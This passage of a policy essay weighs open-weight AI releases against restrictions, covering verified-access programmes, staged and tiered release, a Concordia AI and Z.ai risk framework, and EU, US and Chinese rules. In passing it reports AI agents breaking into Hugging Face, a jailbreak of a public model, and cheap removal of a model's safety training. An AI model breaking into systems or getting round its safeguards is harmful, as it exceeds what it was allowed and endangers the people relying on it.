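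Shevlane and Dafoe think AI often exposes weaknesses in social systems, and that these are hard to patch. Suppose a model can copy anyone's voice from a short recording. A bank can stop identifying callers by voice, but it may need new equipment and months of staff training. A grandmother can't install a patch to protect herself from a caller who sounds like her grandson.

They conclude only that researchers should look at several fields before choosing their rules, not that publishing AI research does more harm than good. They were also writing about research in general. The concern is probably greater for model weights, because an attacker who reads a paper still has to build the model.

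Other researchers have emphasised how publication helps defenders. In 2019 Rowan Zellers and colleagues built Grover, a model that writes fake news, and found that it was also the best detector of its own articles, with 92% accuracy, compared with 73% for the best alternative. But a detector protects readers only if websites use it, and a propagandist can switch to another model.

The marginal-risk framework of Kapoor and colleagues, though not a reply to Shevlane and Dafoe, also supports judging each kind of misuse separately, since it led to opposite conclusions about hacking and fake sexual images.

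Shevlane and Dafoe's own framework can also support publishing. If attackers will soon get the same ability elsewhere, withholding a model may hinder defenders more than attackers. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that open-weight models are only months behind closed models in hacking, and that most of the capable ones are Chinese. He wants the United States to develop safer open-weight models rather than leave their development to China. But safer models would mainly help honest users, because attackers could keep using the less safe ones.

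In 2020, much of the concern about AI was about convincing fake text. Models can now find software flaws, which developers can often fix, so the comparison with publishing software flaws has become more accurate for hacking. It is still poor for biology and fraud. The slogan "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI", which Astral Codex Ten attributes to supporters of open weights, also fits those two areas poorly. For example, owning a voice-copying program doesn't protect anyone from a fake phone call.

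### Lessons that still apply

The effects of restricting AI, like those of licensing and prescription laws, depend partly on what people do when they can't get access. A chatbot that refuses a medical question, for instance, does less harm if the person can see a doctor.

Nuclear history suggests looking for a physical bottleneck before trying to keep an idea secret. The bottleneck could be DNA in biology and chips in training new models. Where there is no bottleneck, as in most hacking, defenders have to rely more on fixing weaknesses quickly.

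Publishing open software doesn't guarantee that anyone will examine it closely. OpenSSL became safer when companies paid people to work on it. An open-weight model also needs people with the time, money and skill to test it, and users who will install a better version.

Restrictions can also drive other countries to develop their own technology. After the United States stopped sharing nuclear information in 1946, Britain built its own bomb. Kahn reports that the British government is now assessing what would happen if it lost access to the best American AI models, partly because of the June 2026 order against Anthropic. The government already has a £500 million fund for developing AI in Britain.

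Rivals may see a restriction as an attempt to keep them behind. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it. According to one study that Hatz reviews, the Soviets saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. An AI agreement that permanently protected one country's lead would probably meet the same objection.

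Hatz also discusses Toby Ord's work on the Manhattan Project, where Soviet spies obtained important secrets despite strict security. Ord concludes that AI developers shouldn't put off safety research until just before they build a very powerful model, because rivals may be close behind, leaving little time for it.

Drug regulation suggests that a government can start with a modest system and improve it. In 1906 American officials could act against a drug only after it went on sale. The 1938 law added reviews before sale, and from 1962 companies also had to prove that their drugs worked. Carpenter and Ezell think AI regulation could also develop through experience, but they warn that this works badly if the first serious failure is an irreversible catastrophe.

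## What arrangements lie between full release and full restriction?

Companies and governments have tried or proposed many arrangements between publishing a model's weights and withholding the model entirely. Some require checks on users, and others require checks on the model before release. Governments can also control the chips that models run on, or the professional services that people use models to provide.

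| Arrangement | Who runs it | What it assumes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified users | The model's provider | Identity and stated purpose are a good guide to behaviour | Leaves out honest people who can't prove their case |
| Staged release | The developer | People can find and fix problems between stages | The last stage is irreversible |
| Access tiers | A regulator or independent testers | Tests show what a model can do in other people's hands | Doesn't bind developers abroad |
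| Concordia AI and Z.ai's framework | The developer | Developers judge their own models strictly | Sets no numerical limits |
| Legal duties for developers | Governments | There is a company to hold responsible | Rarely reaches people who alter a published model |
| Chip controls | Exporting countries | Rivals can't get enough computing power elsewhere | Does little about published models |
| Rules on professional services | Licensing authorities | Someone openly offers the service | Misses private conversations with a general chatbot |

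### Verified users

In February 2026 OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that gives security workers more help with dual-use tasks than the public gets. It began with automated identity checks. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, OpenAI added further levels of access for people willing to do more to prove that they defend computer systems.

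According to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, applicants may have to describe their organisation's security skills, the defensive work they plan and the account they will use. OpenAI considers who they are, the risk, the intended use and how much they could improve security for others. Companies now apply through its Daybreak programme. OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access* that it doesn't expect these checks to prevent all misuse, and it keeps other safeguards.

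By November 2026 Anthropic still offered paired models, with Fable 5.2 available to the public and Mythos 5.2 only to vetted organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Security teams apply for access through one programme and life scientists through another. An earlier programme, Project Glasswing, started with about 50 partners. In June Anthropic said it was adding about 150 more in over 15 countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

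The public version, Fable 5.2, seems to lose little on ordinary work. On one test of scientific research, it scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, a gap Anthropic attributes to tasks where the safeguards interfered. Anthropic's hacking results cover only Mythos 5.2, so they can't be used to measure how much the safeguards limit the public version's hacking ability.

Vetting can't show what a customer will do later, so Fable's 30-day data retention also applies to Mythos users by default. This could be a problem for a hospital that has promised not to let suppliers store its records. Anthropic plans to offer a system that runs the automated checks on data kept in the customer's own infrastructure.

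Any check on applicants will admit some malicious people and reject some honest ones. As an invented example, suppose 10,000 people apply and 100 of them are malicious. If the provider rejects 80% of malicious applicants and 10% of honest ones, it admits 20 malicious people and turns away 990 honest ones. A stricter check would admit fewer malicious people but turn away more honest ones.

A bank's security team can show who it is and what it does more easily than a self-taught researcher who looks for flaws at weekends. Individuals can apply to OpenAI's programme, but Mythos 5.2 is only for organisations. The schemes exclude non-experts almost by design, since applicants have to show that they do professional work. They therefore mostly restore to experts what the public safeguards took away.

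### Why Anthropic couldn't check nationality

The American order of June 2026 restricted access by nationality rather than location, so a French citizen in Chicago had to lose access but an American in Paris did not. An internet address shows a user's approximate location but not their nationality. One business account can also serve thousands of employees, and an app built on the model may pass on questions from people Anthropic has never dealt with.

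Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm on a Friday and had to comply immediately. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the product had reached hundreds of millions of people. With more time, Anthropic could have checked passports when people opened accounts, but it still wouldn't have known who was typing in a given session. Approving whole organisations was more practical, and Mythos 5 began to return that way on 26 June.

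Using a hosted model may not count as an export. American rules can treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, but an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out that "theoretical or potential access" isn't enough. The rules also exclude object code, the form of a program that computers run and people can't easily read. The government's best reply is probably that distillation lets rivals extract some of a model's abilities.

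### Releasing a model in stages

The developer of an open-weight model can also release it gradually. It might first test the model internally, then let selected outsiders examine it, then open a hosted service, and only then publish the weights. At each step, the developer can watch how people use the model and stop if something goes wrong.

Delaying a release helps only if the delay is long enough to fix the flaws people find. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks, but Cyentia found that organisations took 22 days to fix half the flaws in their Google and Microsoft products.

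A developer can stop short of full release by sending the weights only to approved people. Meta did this with its first LLaMA model in February 2023, and someone posted the weights online about a week later. If each of 100 recipients has a 1% chance of leaking a model, the chance that at least one does is 63% (1 − 0.99^100). With 1,000 recipients, a leak is almost certain. Tse and colleagues still include controlled downloads among a developer's options, which seems reasonable when the recipients are a few well-protected laboratories.

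### Tiers based on tests

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes taking decisions about access away from developers. An independent body would sort models into three tiers. Anyone could download models meant for learning, even anonymously. Models for research and development would require registration and identity checks that get stricter as the models get more capable. Only vetted organisations could use the most powerful models, and nobody could publish those models' weights.

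A model's tier would depend on its capabilities, autonomy, purpose and safety record, and on how serious its mistakes could be. The model would go into the highest tier that any of these factors indicates. For example, a moderately capable coding assistant could end up in the top tier because it works for long periods with authority to act on other systems.

But free agent software, like that used against Taiwan, can add independence that isn't built into a model's weights. So testers would have to either put nearly every competent open-weight model in the top tier or ignore what people can easily do with one after downloading it.

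The proposal also includes an international standards body like the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical rules. This comparison is optimistic, because companies follow internet standards to make their products work together, whereas an AI developer might gain customers by ignoring a limit that its competitors obey.

### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

Tse and colleagues wrote their November 2026 framework at Z.ai and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. They cover only models close to the best available and ask a developer to consider four things together.

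One factor is the deployment environment, meaning where people will use the model and who oversees them. A published model could end up in a hospital or in a private project that nobody supervises, so the developer has to plan for very little oversight.

Another factor in the framework is the threat source, meaning who or what might cause harm. It ranks users from ordinary people, who rely on other people's jailbreaks, to groups with the resources of an AI company. Skilled users can make unskilled ones more dangerous by sharing altered models.

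The framework's "enabling capability" is the most that a well-resourced group could get out of the model after fine-tuning it. Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm. Checks on DNA orders and good computer security increase resilience, and open-weight models can too if defenders adopt them quickly enough.

A model crosses the threshold when the other three factors together exceed what society can absorb. A model that is good at hacking might therefore be too dangerous to publish this year but acceptable later, if most organisations are installing updates quickly by then.

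The developer then puts the model in a green, yellow or red zone. It can publish a green model in full. A yellow model needs a staged or restricted release, such as access for vetted researchers or a hosted service, while testing continues. The developer suspends the release of a red model. If a published model later turns out to be red, only other people's defences and the websites that distribute it can reduce the damage.

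The framework recommends outside audits for models more capable than the best closed ones, and standard tests for those that match them. Models well below that level need only simplified tests. Developers should also retest a model after any important change, such as a change to its training data or the tools it can use.

Societal resilience varies by country, but released weights reach every country on the same day. A model that a country with well-funded security agencies could handle might do serious damage in one without them. Z.ai would have to either plan for the least prepared country, which could rule out most powerful releases, or accept more risk on other people's behalf.

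The framework also relies on overall judgement instead of numbers, so two honest developers could put the same model in different zones. It cites GLM-5.3 as an example of a careful staged release, despite that model's weak safeguards. It leaves out the danger of AI systems escaping human control because Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes this worse. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, after all, came from a closed developer.

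### What European law asks of open models

The EU's AI Act normally requires developers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. Developers are exempt if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, design and information on how to use it. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

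The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of these models have to test them, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity, even if the weights are public. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, explains these duties in more detail.

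Someone who changes a model substantially can become its provider under the law. The European Commission's rough test is whether the change took more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. MAIAM cites an experiment that removed the safety training from a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters for under $200. People who make the most worrying changes would therefore usually fall far below the threshold.

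### American testing and Chinese models

The United States has no equivalent federal law, and its testing before release is mostly voluntary. After an executive order of 2 June 2026, Anthropic promised government testers early access to its most capable models and their safeguards. But the tests have no published pass mark. The government helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but ordered access restrictions three days after it because of a report of a jailbreak. Anthropic found that even its small Haiku 4.5 model could reproduce the one attack demonstration in the report.

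Anthropic has an obvious interest in playing down the incident, but it accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models if a law sets out a clear and fair process. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* opposes banning open models but argues that their developers should also have to reduce foreseeable risks.

A testing law would be harder to apply to a Chinese developer, so American proposals mostly concern the companies that use or host Chinese models. Officials have threatened sanctions and discussed making companies liable for hosting these models, according to Lawfare. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reported that in October the government made public an order banning DeepSeek from civilian federal systems.

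On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's committee on China published a joint report that compares Chinese AI to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later spent $5 billion to remove it. Finding every copy of an AI model would be harder, because companies can alter it, rename it and build it into other products.

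The report's 12 recommendations include banning Chinese models from federal systems and contracts and removing them from sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The committees also want a national programme to produce American open-weight models, with public computing power and lawful access to leading American models for training.

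That programme may matter more than the bans, because companies have good reasons to choose Chinese models. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, reports that American models cost up to 30 times as much per token. In August, 60% of American requests through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. OpenRouter users probably compare prices more than most people do, so this figure overstates the share in the whole economy, but it also leaves out companies that run the models on their own computers.

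Uren finds the report vague about security. It warns that ordinary tests may miss problems in Chinese models, but that could be true of any AI system. DoorDash, one of the companies the committees questioned, said it treats everything a model produces as untrusted and checks that nobody has tampered with the model's files. These precautions would also protect a company using an American model.

The Trump administration has considered the milder measure of requiring companies to state on their websites that they use Chinese AI. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reported that officials hoped to discourage such use without new restrictions, but that it was unclear whether the idea had much support. Companies can only disclose their use of Chinese AI if they know about it. Cursor, an American programming tool, built its Composer 2 model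 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, so a customer could easily have relied on a Chinese model without realising it. Readers also can't tell from a notice about a model's origin whether the model is safe.

### China's own position

China's government promotes open models and asks developers to publish them responsibly. The House report quotes an instruction from the State Council, China's cabinet, to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". The committees see this as a plan to make other countries dependent. They may be partly right, but Chinese companies also gain free improvements and publicity, much as Meta did with Llama.

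China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, recommends but does not require that developers and open-source communities agree on common rules, tell users about a model's risks and specify prohibited uses. The binding Chinese rules on generative AI, in force since 2023, mainly cover services offered to the public in China, which may need a security assessment and registration. They were not written to control what foreigners do with downloaded weights.

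This openness may not last. According to the House report, Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, and some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model with such terms could also lose its exemption as an open model. If access were restricted, foreign users could keep the copies they already had but might not get the next version.

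### Controls on chips and hosting companies

Governments can restrict the hardware that developers need. FDD (2025), a Washington research institute that favours a tough policy on China, wants export controls to focus on chips, the networks that connect them, advanced memory and technical know-how. It argues that such controls raise China's costs and delay its models. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) agrees that the controls limit Chinese computing power but notes that DeepSeek still developed competitive models, partly because developers keep finding ways to use less computing power.

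Both can be right, because a control may slow a company without stopping it. Nobody can observe how good DeepSeek's models would have been with unlimited chips. Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries instead of importing them. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department announced a rule meant to prevent this.

Applying export controls to the weights themselves would be much harder. As *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains, a January 2025 US rule covered the weights of certain advanced closed models but excluded published ones. The government dropped the rule before enforcing it. Just Security argues that controls on open models would force developers to check everyone who downloads one, which would end open access.

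Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for dropping ineffective export controls and relying more on the companies that provide access to models. This could work fairly well for the largest open-weight models, which most people can run only on rented chips, but less well for models small enough to run on a laptop.

### Rules on professional advice

Most of these arrangements aim to stop malicious users. Rules on professional services address bad advice given to honest people, and they apply whether the model behind the service is open or closed.

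In August 2025 Illinois banned companies from offering therapy by AI. Only licensed professionals may provide therapy there. They can use AI for paperwork and, with the client's consent, for some supporting tasks such as analysing recorded sessions, but they can't let it make treatment decisions or conduct therapy. Violations carry fines of up to $10,000. Other states have lighter rules. Utah requires mental health chatbots to tell users that they aren't human, and California prohibits AI systems from implying that they hold a healthcare licence.

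The Illinois law is easiest to enforce against a company that advertises an AI therapist. It does much less about people who confide in a general chatbot or run an open-weight model themselves. Without an AI therapist, some people may see a human one, but others may get no help or turn to a general chatbot not designed for people in distress. There doesn't yet seem to be good evidence on how many do each.

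### Should small developers be exempt?

Critics often object that mandatory testing would drive out the universities, volunteers and small companies that make open models useful. Suppose a full set of safety tests costs $1 million (an invented figure). The tests would add 0.2% to the cost of a model that a company spends $500 million to train, but they would multiply the cost of a university's $200,000 model by six.

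Rules can exempt small models, as most of the proposals already do. The EU's extra duties apply only to models with systemic risk, MAIAM would let anyone publish a model in its lowest tier, and Tse and colleagues recommend light treatment for models well below the best. A university that fine-tunes a small model to translate a rare language would have few obligations under any of them.

It is hard to decide which models are small enough to exempt. Training compute is easy to measure in advance, but developers keep building more capable models with the same amount. Even the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash could build a working exploit. An exemption based on size alone would have to be revised often to exclude such models. A cheap preliminary test of dangerous abilities would be a better guide, and only models that do well on it would need the expensive tests.
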